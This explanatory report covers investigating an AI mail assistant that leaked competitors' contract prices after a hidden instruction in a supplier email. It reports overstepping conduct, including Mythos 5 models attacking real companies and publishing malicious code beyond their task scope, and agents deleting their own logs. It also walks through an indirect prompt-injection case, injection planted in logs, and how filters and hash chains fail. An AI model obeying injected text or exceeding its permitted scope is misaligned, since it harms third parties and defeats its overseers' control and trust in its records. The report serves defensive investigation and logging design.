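The arguments that the mail tool executed contain the whole reply that left the company. The reply quotes prices from four competitors' contracts, so the manufacturer has four companies to notify about a disclosure. The search had returned six competitors' contracts, so two reached the model but not the supplier. The trace contains no other call that sent anything outside. The mail server's log confirms that the supplier's server accepted the message, but doesn't show whether anyone read it.

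The assistant sent the email from its own account while carrying out clerk 14's request. The clerk never saw the draft, and nobody had to approve it. Mishra and Sharad stress that records of this kind link an action to the delegation it ran under, even when injected text prompted the action, and do not establish anyone's intent. The clerk's name in the record is therefore not evidence that the clerk wanted to disclose the prices.

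The investigator opens the prompt for the second model call to find the text that preceded the disclosure. It contains the system prompt, the clerk's request, the supplier's email and the contracts. Only the email comes from outside, and it includes a request for competitors' prices. That text was already in the prompt for the first call, so it preceded both the broad search and the draft.

The passage was in the supplier's email, which arrived the previous afternoon. The assistant fetched the email because the clerk had asked about new messages. The stored original contains formatting that hid the passage from human readers. The passage survived conversion to plain text and appears in the cleaned copy.

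Two guardrail filters checked the draft, and neither covered prices. The trace contains no check of the incoming email, either because no such check existed or because its log failed. To find out which, the investigator looks up the application's configuration for that day and finds only the two filters. The system prompt's confidentiality instruction applied, but the model did not follow it.

To find out who else was exposed, the investigator must look beyond this trace. Other tasks may have fetched the same email. The supplier may also have sent the passage to other mailboxes in slightly different words, which a search for an identical hash would miss. The investigator should also look for replies that quote any contract belonging to a company other than the recipient. Mishra and Sharad point out that, with delegation identifiers, a single query can list every document or message that one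 delegated task touched across all tools.

A search like this can miss whole groups of records. Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three break-ins by its models, but it overlooked a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. It noticed them in August 2026 while collecting material for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case as serious. The manufacturer's investigator should therefore start from a list of every application and mailbox that could have received the passage, and check that the search covers each one. A list drawn from the logs alone would omit any application that wasn't logging.

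At this point the investigator can write that on 17 November the assistant, acting on a clerk's request, emailed four competitors' contract prices to the supplier. The investigator can add that the assistant had already received an email from the supplier's mail system with a concealed request for those prices, but not that this email caused the disclosure.

### What each missing record would cost

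The table removes one type of record at a time and assumes that the others survive.

| Missing record | Finding lost | What the investigator could still say |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompts | The hidden passage and the contracts reached the model | The assistant fetched them shortly before the reply |
| Model outputs | The model, not later software, put the prices in the reply | The reply contained the prices |
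| Original copy of the email | Somebody had hidden the passage from human readers | The passage was in the text the model received |
| Contract search record | The permission filter let the assistant search every contract | Seven contracts were in the prompt |
| Guardrail decisions | Both filters ran and approved the draft | Nothing stopped the email |
| Tool-call record | The model's request produced message 550917, with the recipient unchanged | The model asked to send a reply, and the supplier's server accepted an email four seconds later |
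| Outgoing mail log | The supplier's server accepted the email | The mail tool reported that it had submitted the email |
| Trace identifier | This search, this draft and this email belong to the same task | They happened within seconds of each other |
| Source labels in the prompt | The passage in the prompt came from email 88213 | The same words also appear in that email |

Some of these losses are harder to make up for than others. Without the outgoing mail log, the manufacturer could ask its mail provider or, as a less desirable option, the supplier, but nobody can recreate a prompt that the application never stored.

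Source labels are needed because comparing a prompt with an email doesn't always establish where a passage came from. The same words could appear in two emails, or in an email and a colleague's note quoting it. Without the labels, an investigator who picks the likelier source will often be right, but can't tell from the remaining records when the choice is wrong.

### Correct guesses and supported findings

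*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle a gap like this. The test used saved runs from AgentDojo Banking, a public test environment in which agents do tasks for customers of a simulated bank while an attacker can plant instructions in documents. The agents had written a short explanation before each tool call and listed the inputs it was based on, with labels such as "in-3".

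A fixed rule picked one action and one value, such as an account number, from each of 64 runs. Another 32 runs had nothing suitable to pick. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then investigated each case. They had to identify whether the value appeared in the customer's request, which earlier records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. They could also answer that the evidence was insufficient.

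In one case, the agent reads a bill containing an account number and then sends money to that account, citing "in-3". Two versions of the evidence differ only in whether they include a table that maps "in-3" to the bill. Sonnet named the bill both times. The table supports this finding because anyone can use it to trace the label to the record. Without the table, Sonnet guessed correctly, but only someone with access to the full record could know that.

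The answer depended on the table in 28 of the 64 cases. In the rest, for example, the agent had cited nothing, so there was no label to look up. The results for the 28 cases were:

| Answers in the 28 cases | Sonnet, no table | Sonnet, with table | Luna, no table | Luna, with table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 0 | 24 | 0 | 21 |
| Correctly declined to decide | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
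| Unsupported claim | 26 | 4 | 21 | 5 |
| Unsupported claim that happened to be right | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Other error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The fourth row counts part of the third.)

Sonnet found every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so its unsupported claims didn't come from missed records. When a link was missing, it filled in the most plausible candidate. Four of its 26 unsupported claims were wrong, and they looked the same as the other 22. Nine of Luna's 21 unsupported claims were wrong.

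The problem would hardly have shown up in an ordinary accuracy score. Across all 64 cases, restoring the table raised the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record only from 46 to 49, but raised the number justified by the supplied evidence from 26 to 49. The table's main effect on Sonnet was therefore to make answers that were already correct checkable. For Luna, matching answers rose from 43 to 49 and justified answers from 38 to 49.

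Asking a second model would not have helped much, because in 11 cases without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer. Replacing labels like "in-3" with random strings, which give no hint about order, did not reliably help either. Luna's unsupported claims fell from 21 to 14, but Sonnet still made 26. In an earlier comparison in the same paper, Yun and colleagues gave the models the agent's own explanation as well as the tool log. Luna then found the right records in 55 cases instead of 60, and Sonnet in 63 instead of 64. Luna also made nine unsupported claims about what the customer had asked for, up from one, although neither version included the customer's request.

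A short conventional program did better than either model. It searched for the value, looked up the labels where a table existed and made no decision where one didn't. It was right in all 64 cases, both with and without the table. Even with the complete table, the evidence didn't justify 15 of each model's 64 answers. For questions that only require finding a string and looking up a label, an investigator should use a program and keep the language model for text that needs interpretation.

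The study is small, and all its cases come from 13 tasks in one simulated bank. Each model answered once per condition, so some differences between conditions may be chance. Yun and colleagues removed the tables themselves, so their figures do not show how often real companies lose them. No human investigators took part. I expect an experienced investigator would decline more often than Sonnet did, but people are also tempted to name the obvious source.

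The application should store the link between each piece of content and its source, as well as the content itself. A label such as "in-3" may mean a bill in one run and a customer's letter in the next, so the application has to save the table of labels with each run. Whoever exports records for a lawyer or an outside investigator has to include that table. If the application never recorded the link, the report should call the source unresolved, even if it seems obvious. The investigator should also note which records supported each finding, because a table that turns up later can support what was previously only a guess.

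### Why the order of events does not prove the cause

Even a complete set of links between records doesn't establish why the model acted. Yun and colleagues note that an agent's citation records what the agent stated, not what influenced it. In the mail case, the links prove that the hidden passage was in the prompt before the model searched for prices, but the model might have run the same search without it.

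Reading the transcript closely is a poor way to find what caused an action. Shah (2026) reports in *Causal Agent Replay* that the best language-model judges pick an agent's faulty step only about 14% of the time on a benchmark where that step is already known. Shah adds that the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the one that decided on it. Here, the mail tool sent the prices, but the model had put them in the draft one call earlier. An attacker can also supply a plausible reason for the action, so *AttriGuard* (2026), a defence against indirect injection, does not use plausibility to decide what caused a tool call.

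In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had apparently attacked real companies because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning. After further tests, it concluded that the reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements.

Questioning the model afterwards has a similar weakness. Anthropic paused the transcript of one attack at many points and asked the model, Claude Mythos 5, whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when it was assured that the operators would not read the reply. If the manufacturer's investigator asks the assistant why it quoted the prices, the answer may suggest something to look for, but the assistant doesn't remember the incident.

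### Why a replay can differ from the original

Rerunning a prompt on a hosted model may not reproduce the original output, even if nothing else has changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests with the same seed to a model run by an outside provider. None of the four pairs of calls they could compare gave the same text, whereas all 34 calls did on a system they controlled. Four pairs is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. But Shah explains that hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, the least random setting, because the provider processes many customers' requests together and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. A model that runs alone on a local machine with a fixed seed can produce identical output each time.

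The software around the model can also make a replay differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved an agent environment at 24 points and restored it from copies with identical hashes. A fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, and tools failed at random. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 of the 24 when 20% failed. But in every case, five restored copies matched one another exactly. The saved copies had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and once the researchers restored that too, every run matched the original. So even if all the replays agree, an investigator should still compare them with the logged original.

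The original run also shows only one of several things the model might have done. In one of the break-ins Anthropic studied, an internal research model identified its target as a real system and stopped attacking. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so its stopping in the original run was probably luck. Likewise, the mail assistant's leak could be a typical or a rare response to the hidden passage.

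Yun and colleagues also tried to test a cause by removing the suspect text, but only one case qualified. They ran it twice unchanged and twice with the text removed, and the incident recurred in neither condition (0 of 2 each). This result can't show whether the text caused the incident, because the incident didn't recur even with the text in place. Two runs are also far too few, since an incident that recurs in 78% of replays would still be missing from both runs about one time in twenty.

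### Testing the suspect text with repeated runs

To support a claim that the suspect text caused the incident, the investigator has to run the task many times with the text and many times without it, and compare how often the incident occurs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that an agent failed because of something in its history should rest on such tests, or on a method validated using them.

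For the mail case, the runs need the logged prompt, the exact model version and settings, and a mail tool that is simulated so that no more prices leave the company. The investigator decides before the runs what counts as a leak, such as any reply containing a price from another supplier's contract. A program can check the replies for such prices, which avoids the errors a language-model judge would add.

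By the second model call, the prompt already contains seven contracts, perhaps because the passage influenced the search. Removing the passage at that point would test only its effect on the draft. To measure its whole effect, the investigator has to remove it before the first call and let the model generate the search query again. This replay needs the contract index as it stood on 17 November, because the new query may differ from the original.

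The comparison should also change as little else as possible. Deleting a passage shortens the prompt, so it is useful to add a condition that replaces the passage with harmless text of the same length. Each part of the prompt should keep its original role. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments in which models explicitly corrected the same wrong statement at rates that differed by 23 to 93 percentage points, depending on whether it appeared as the model's own thought or as text from a user, tool or memory. Testing the passage alone in a fresh conversation would change even more. Anthropic reports that when separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result from one break-in by itself, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions.

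*AgentSentry* (2026), another defence against injection, suggests a fuller design with four conditions, which pair either the user's real request or a neutral substitute with either the original outside text or a cleaned version. Each condition is run more than once. If the assistant still searches for all suppliers' prices when the clerk's request is replaced, but stops when the email is cleaned, the email is causing the search. If the prompt had contained fifty outside documents, the investigator would first need a shortlist. *TracLLM* (2025) and *AttnTrace* (2025) describe tools that could help make one by looking for the texts behind a known bad output.

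Both rates affect how much the runs prove. The figures below are invented, except for the counts in the last row, which match those in the removal test by Yun and colleagues.

| Leaks with the passage | Leaks without it | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 | 3 of 100 | The passage makes a leak much more likely |
| 62 of 100 | 55 of 100 | The assistant often leaks anyway; any effect of the passage is uncertain |
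| 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Very little, because chance could easily produce the difference |
| 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Nothing |

In the top row, the leak rates differ by 59 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 69. If about 3 runs in 100 leak without the passage, at most 3 of the 62 leaks would have happened anyway, and at least 59, or 95%, needed the passage. These results would justify writing that the hidden passage very probably caused the disclosure on 17 November, but not that it certainly did, because the original run could have been one of the few that leak regardless.

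In the case shown in the second row, blocking hidden text would barely reduce the leaks, so the manufacturer would do better to restrict which contracts the assistant can read.

In the top row, the leak needs both the passage and the access to competitors' contracts. Removing either one would stop it, so someone who tested only one would call it the whole cause. Shah handles this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over all combinations of the others. In an artificial example where two steps had to go wrong together, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 of the responsibility and a third, irrelevant step almost none. Shah has tested it only on artificial examples, where the right answer was known in advance.

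### Two investigations that used repeated runs

Anthropic used this approach on a break-in in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. It reran the model from points near the harmful actions, with and without a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, and in 40% when three of the model's turns followed it. The size of this difference, and the way it shrinks steadily as the reminder moves further back in the prompt, are good evidence that the reminder affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic trusts comparisons like this more than any single rate, because a language model graded the outcomes and its errors should affect each condition similarly.

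In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model had written that the project's maintainer was simulated, but missing information doesn't seem to explain the attack. Nobody could have established this from the transcript. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added statements that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. With 16 such additions, it attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

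These tests work only if the model treats the replay like the original. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often. A mail assistant has less reason to suspect a test, but odd results from a simulated tool could make it suspicious.

Replay results also depend on the exact model version. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the same incident from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. If the provider has withdrawn the version that answered the manufacturer's clerk, the investigator can test only a successor. A leak in those tests would show that the passage can mislead a related model, but if the successor never leaked, the cause of the November disclosure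 would remain unknown.

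## Protecting, limiting and keeping the logs

An investigator can reconstruct the mail case because the trace contains the hidden passage, the contracts and the clerk's request. The same contents make the trace risky to keep. An intruder who gets into the log store could read every contract the assistant has searched, and a language model that reviews the trace could itself follow the supplier's hidden instruction. Some people will also have a motive to alter the log, since it may be the only proof of what happened.

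### Storage that the agent can't change

The mail assistant can only search contracts and send email, so it cannot edit its own log. A coding agent that runs commands may well be able to, because it often works on the machine that holds its log file, under an account that can write to the file. If a planted instruction leads the agent to delete the file, the record of that instruction is lost. The agent can also delete the file without an attacker's involvement, for example if someone asks it to free up disk space.

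Companies can prevent log tampering by sending each record immediately to append-only storage on a separate system. This storage accepts new records but blocks changes to existing ones, including deletion, until a set date. Cloud providers often call this "object lock". The gateway or orchestration code should write the records, using a credential that the agent's tools can't reach. The agent's account also shouldn't have permission to turn logging off.

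*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a design, in which a service on a separate machine decides whether each tool call may run and logs every decision. The agent's machine holds neither the policies nor the keys, so taking it over doesn't let an attacker rewrite the log of earlier decisions.

### A chain of three records

Storage administrators may still be able to alter the logs, but hash chaining makes such changes visible. The technique is decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Haber and Stornetta with linking hashes to time-stamp documents, and Schneier and Kelsey with protecting logs on machines that an attacker might later take over.

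Each record in a hash chain contains the hash of the record before it. The software then calculates the record's own hash from that value and the record's content:

own hash = H(previous hash, content)

Here is a chain of three records from the mail case, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search returned seven contracts | 0000 | a41c |
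| 2 | Model drafted a reply quoting competitors' prices | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Mail tool sent message 550917 | 7e09 | c3d2 |

Suppose someone changes record 2 to "Model drafted a reply giving a delivery date". The new content produces a hash, say 19bf, that doesn't match the stored 7e09. If the person replaces 7e09 with 19bf in record 2, record 3 still lists 7e09 as the previous hash. Correcting that entry changes record 3's own hash, so the person would also have to update every later record in the log.

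A person who controls the whole log can alter it and recalculate all the hashes, and the new chain will pass every check. Someone can detect the change only by comparing the chain with a copy of the original last hash, c3d2, held by an outside party. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges that its own log has this weakness. It adds that the beginning of a valid chain is also a valid chain, so if someone deletes record 3, the first two records still pass every check. The outside party therefore needs the number of records as well as the last hash.

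### What the Agent Flight Recorder adds

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a logging system for agents that publishes such outside copies automatically. The system records each action from the model's proposal to its effect, but deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning text. It chains the records and groups them into batches, typically of 100. Within a batch, it hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. In a batch of 100, anyone who holds that final hash needs only about seven other hashes to check that a record belongs to the batch, and doesn't need to see the other 99 records.

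The system combines each batch's hash with the previous batch's hash and posts the 32-byte result to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy. The company keeps the records themselves in encrypted form.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions and counted how often each layer of the system revealed it.

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | With batch hashes | With published hashes |
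|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete a record | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swap the order of records | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Substitute a different, internally consistent history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain alone missed changes to the last record because no later record contained its hash. Batch hashes caught these changes in the test, where the 10,000 records exactly filled batches of 100. In live use, up to 99 recent records would be in an unfinished batch, which has no hash yet.

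These results mostly confirm that the software behaves as its design implies. The last row matters most when an agent or administrator can rewrite the whole log, because they would recalculate the hashes instead of leaving a broken link.

The protection adds little overhead. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, but a production system could do this in the background. Publishing hashes for 100,000 records would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the fees assumed in the paper. Nearly all of these measurements used simulated agent activity. The real runs that Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed contained only 38 events.

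They also planted failures in simulated logs and tried to find them. A text search for guardrail checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the named field returned just that one. This is a good argument for structured fields, though they wrote both the failures and the queries. The result is not evidence about the hashing.

Most companies don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a hash chain in write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that a public ledger becomes worthwhile when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record keeper. The manufacturer could face such a dispute if a competitor sued over the leaked prices. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log that a company runs itself still requires others to trust the company. Sending the latest hash and record count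 to an outside auditor every hour would probably settle most courts' and customers' doubts about whether the log was changed later, as long as both sides accept the auditor.

### What a hash chain can't show

A hash chain protects records only after they are written. If the mail tool had recorded "sent a delivery date" when it sent the prices, the chain would preserve the false entry. If the agent had sent an email by a route that bypassed the logging, every hash would still match, because the email was never recorded in the chain.

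*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this formally and cites an experiment that illustrates it. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the hash chain's failure follows from how it works, since a record that was false or missing from the start breaks no link.

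Bindschaedler and colleagues say their system doesn't attempt completeness. They also accept a limit that Schneier and Kelsey described in 1999. After an attacker takes over the logging machine, nobody can trust new entries, though earlier ones remain protected. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make the log harder to bypass, but they haven't built this.

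A simpler safeguard is to compare logs that different programs write. Every message that the mail server accepted from the assistant's account should have a matching tool-call record. If the server lists 412 messages for a day and the agent's log lists 411, a missing record in the agent's log is a likely explanation. A SIEM can run this comparison daily if both logs contain the message number.

### Hostile text in the log

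A complete log of the mail case contains the supplier's hidden instruction. Many security teams now use language models to summarise alerts and investigate incidents, and a model that reads the log could follow that instruction, so the log can become a route for indirect prompt injection. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends assuming that attackers can write text that appears word for word in security logs, and treating those logs as untrusted input.

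*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how models behave when cloud logs contain planted instructions. Shah, who works for Amazon but did the study independently, wrote 32 attack entries and 10 harmless ones across five kinds of log. Eight models acted as debugging assistants with tools for reading logs and running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect. Each model processed each attack entry five times under each set of instructions, for 160 trials per model per set.

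The table shows how often the first dangerous command a model tried to run was exactly the planted one.

| Model | Told to investigate and fix problems | Told to report and not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
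| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Adding one instruction not to carry out fixes nearly eliminated the problem for seven of the eight models. This precaution is easy to add, but Llama's 30% rate means a team can't rely on it without testing its own model.

Counting only exact matches to the planted commands also understates the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it tried other dangerous commands in 19% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it. Llama tried dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless logs, which suggests that it often follows any log text that resembles an instruction.

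Microsoft's filter and an open-source filter each detected only one of the 32 attack entries, and Google's detected none, although all three detected the same text outside a log. AWS's filter did not inspect tool results. A company should therefore test its filter on text in the format its logs use.

The test ran in April 2026 on models that are now several generations old, and Shah wrote all the attacks. The assistants could run any command, which many real ones can't, so Shah describes the results as an upper bound on the harm to more restricted agents. The results are weaker evidence about a model that only classifies alerts.

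Shah's main safeguard is to restrict the model's tools. A model that can only read logs can't change anything, whatever the logs contain. If it needs to make changes, a person should confirm each one, and separate software should check each proposed command against a policy. At the manufacturer, the model that reviews traces should not have the mail tool.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests defenses for models that classify security logs, including marking log fields as untrusted data, removing suspicious phrases and forcing the answer into a fixed form, such as "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". The paper treats these as baselines, not complete solutions. A fixed form prevents the model from passing on text from the log, but planted text can still change the answer from "malicious" to "benign". A model's verdict alone should therefore not close an alert or delete a record.

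In EchoLeak, a browser sent the data out by loading an address, so a log viewer that loads images from logged answers could repeat the leak.

### Whether to store the text at all

Many developers log only metadata, such as the model's name, response time, token counts and error type, and store prompts only when they need them to investigate a particular problem. *How do you log LLM API calls without storing user prompts?*, a discussion on the DeepLearning.AI forum, sets out this position. Prompts may contain private messages, customers' documents and business secrets, which nobody should keep longer than necessary. If developers need real prompts, one contributor would require explicit authorisation for a narrow incident, encryption, a log of who read the text, and a deletion date. OpenTelemetry's conventions also leave prompts out by default, and an earlier version explained that this was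 partly because very long prompts can slow an application down.

People who investigate attacks tend to want the text itself. David C, for example, advises that logs may need to include full inputs and outputs. Even developers who prefer metadata recognize its limits. *What do you log when you cannot store raw LLM prompts?*, another discussion on the same forum, lists failures that metadata only partly explains, including refusals, bad tool-call arguments and users' reports of wrong answers.

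The case for metadata is strong for ordinary faults, because developers can usually reproduce a fault with an invented prompt. It is much weaker for injections, because nobody can invent a test prompt containing an attacker's instruction without knowing the instruction. Authorising prompt capture after an incident doesn't help either. The competitor complained in December, too late to capture the prompt from 17 November.

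The privacy objection still applies, because the mail assistant's log would collect contract prices and staff correspondence in one place. A single break-in there could do more damage than the original leak. The log would also keep copies of emails that people believe they have deleted.

A workable compromise is to record the text automatically but require authorisation to read it. The extra risk of storing the text seems justified for an agent that reads outside text and can send, pay or delete. Metadata is probably enough for a tool that only suggests titles for internal documents.

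Metadata can also reveal the contents of prompts. Storing a hash of each prompt instead of its text, as some teams do, may not protect the contents, because anyone can hash a list of likely prompts and look for a match. If the hashed text is only a price, a computer can try every plausible price in moments. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret value, prevents this kind of guessing as long as the key stays secret. Error messages and web headers can also contain pieces of prompts, even if the application never deliberately logs them.

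### Ways to limit what people can read

Redaction removes sensitive details before storage. In the mail case, it might replace each contract price with "[PRICE]". The investigator's first search, which looked for the competitor's prices in the assistant's replies, would then find nothing. Redaction software also misses some secrets and sometimes deletes part of an attack by mistake.

Tokenisation replaces each sensitive value with a consistent stand-in and keeps the real values in a separate, protected table. (These stand-ins are unrelated to the tokens a model processes.) If "PRICE-481" appears in both a contract and the reply, an analyst can tell that the price leaked without learning what it was. An investigator with access to the table can look up the competitor's price and search for its stand-in. The software can only replace values it recognises, so a price written out in words may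 stay readable and not match.

Another method is to encrypt the full text in a separate store and send the SIEM only metadata and a pointer to each text. Analysts can work from the metadata and request the text when an alert justifies it. The text stays complete, but SIEM rules can't search it, so any check of the wording has to run before encryption or inside the protected store.

The Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each record with its own key, so an auditor who needs three records out of a thousand can receive just three keys. The system derives those keys from a batch key, so anyone who obtains it can open the whole batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues explain that destroying one record's key to delete that record achieves nothing while the batch key exists. In their formula, the batch key comes from a master secret, so destroying the batch key would not be enough either if someone kept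 that secret.

Destroying keys solves one conflict between privacy and integrity. Deleting a record would break a hash chain, so *aiAuthZ* destroys the key instead, which makes the encrypted contents unreadable and leaves the hashes in place. The chain still shows that the service made a decision and what it was. However, someone could guess a short or predictable text from an ordinary hash, and Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys always satisfies European data protection law.

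Short retention limits how much an intruder can steal, but it also routinely deletes evidence. If the manufacturer kept prompts for 30 days, it would delete the 17 November prompt on 17 December. The complaint arrived early enough for the company to impose a legal hold, an instruction to stop routine deletion of records that a dispute or investigation may need. The hold also has to cover encryption keys and the tables that link stand-ins to the original values, because the stored text may be useless without them.

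| Method | Evidence it destroys |
|---|---|
| Metadata only | The hidden passage, the retrieved contracts and the wording of the reply |
| Redaction | The removed values, and any part of the attack removed with them |
| Tokenisation | The real values, if the company loses the table |
| Encrypted store with pointers | Nothing while the store and keys survive; all the text if either is lost |
| Short retention | Everything older than the limit |
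| Legal hold | Nothing further, but it can't restore what the company has already deleted |

An encrypted store with pointers is best for the mail assistant because it is the only method that hides the text from most staff while keeping the attack's wording intact.

### Volume and storage

The following estimate assumes 10,000 model calls a day, each with a 50,000-token prompt, a 500-token answer and 2 KB of metadata, at four bytes per token. It leaves out images, attachments and compression.

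| | Per call | Per day | Over 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 200 KB | 2 GB | 366 GB |
| Answers | 2 KB | 20 MB | 3.7 GB |
| Metadata | 2 KB | 20 MB | 3.7 GB |
| Total | 204 KB | 2.04 GB | 373 GB |

The total grows almost in proportion to prompt length, so 200,000-token prompts would produce about 8 GB a day. An agent that makes three calls per task would produce roughly three times as much data from 10,000 tasks, because it resends much of the same text at each step. Storing each contract and system prompt once could remove most of that repetition.

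Six months of text at this rate would fit on an ordinary laptop. It becomes expensive mainly if the company sends it all to a SIEM that charges by volume. Sending only the metadata would reduce the SIEM's share to about 1% of the total. The hashing adds very little, since 10,000 of the Agent Flight Recorder's records, at 512 bytes each, take up about 5 MB.

Tiered storage reduces the cost further. A company might keep metadata in the SIEM for a year, the last month or two of text in storage that responds immediately, and older text in a cheap archive that can take hours to return a file. This suits investigators, who usually need a few old traces and can wait for them. The archive is less suitable for searching all past prompts for a newly discovered attack, so the company should estimate in advance how long that would take.

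Companies also save money by dropping log sources or fields, which can disable detection rules without anyone noticing. Help Net Security's *A hollowed out data layer is making CISOs fly blind*, an opinion piece, explains that the team drops the data in one system while the rule runs in another, and nobody checks that the rule still receives the data it needs. If the manufacturer stopped forwarding the number of contracts each search returned, a rule that looked for unusually broad searches would keep running but never fire again.

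An alert for sources that stop sending data would not detect this, because the contract store would still send its other fields. The article recommends listing the sources and fields that each rule needs before cutting any. It promotes software for making this list, but a small team could start with a spreadsheet. After every change, a team can also generate a harmless test event for each important rule and confirm the alert arrives.

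### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for systems it classifies as high-risk. These are either systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III or AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

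The manufacturer's mail assistant probably belongs to neither group, since answering suppliers' questions about orders is not one of these uses. The CV-scoring system in David C's example would probably be high-risk.

Three articles of the Act set out the main logging duties. The Act distinguishes between a provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. A company that builds a hiring tool for its own use can be both.

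| Article | Who it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the system's design | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs of events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other systems, it mentions neither prompts nor outputs, so a company could perhaps comply with logs that contain too little detail to reconstruct an injection. It also does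 not require hash chains.

The retention period must be at least six months and suit the system's purpose. The European Commission's *Article 26* also allows other laws, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Authorities can ask providers for access to the logs under Article 21, which appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act.

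Six months may be too short a time to keep logs for security purposes. Help Net Security cites IBM figures for breaches that last more than 200 days, and a company that deleted its logs after 183 days would have lost those from the first weeks of any such breach.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the text of Articles 12, 19 or 26. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system put on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

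The amendment also moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act, including these three articles, does not directly apply. For the regulated products that remain, the European Commission may limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where other safety laws give equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

The amendment also lets the EU's AI Office order companies it supervises to retain data the office needs to check compliance. Such an order works like a legal hold, so these companies need a way to suspend automatic deletion at short notice.
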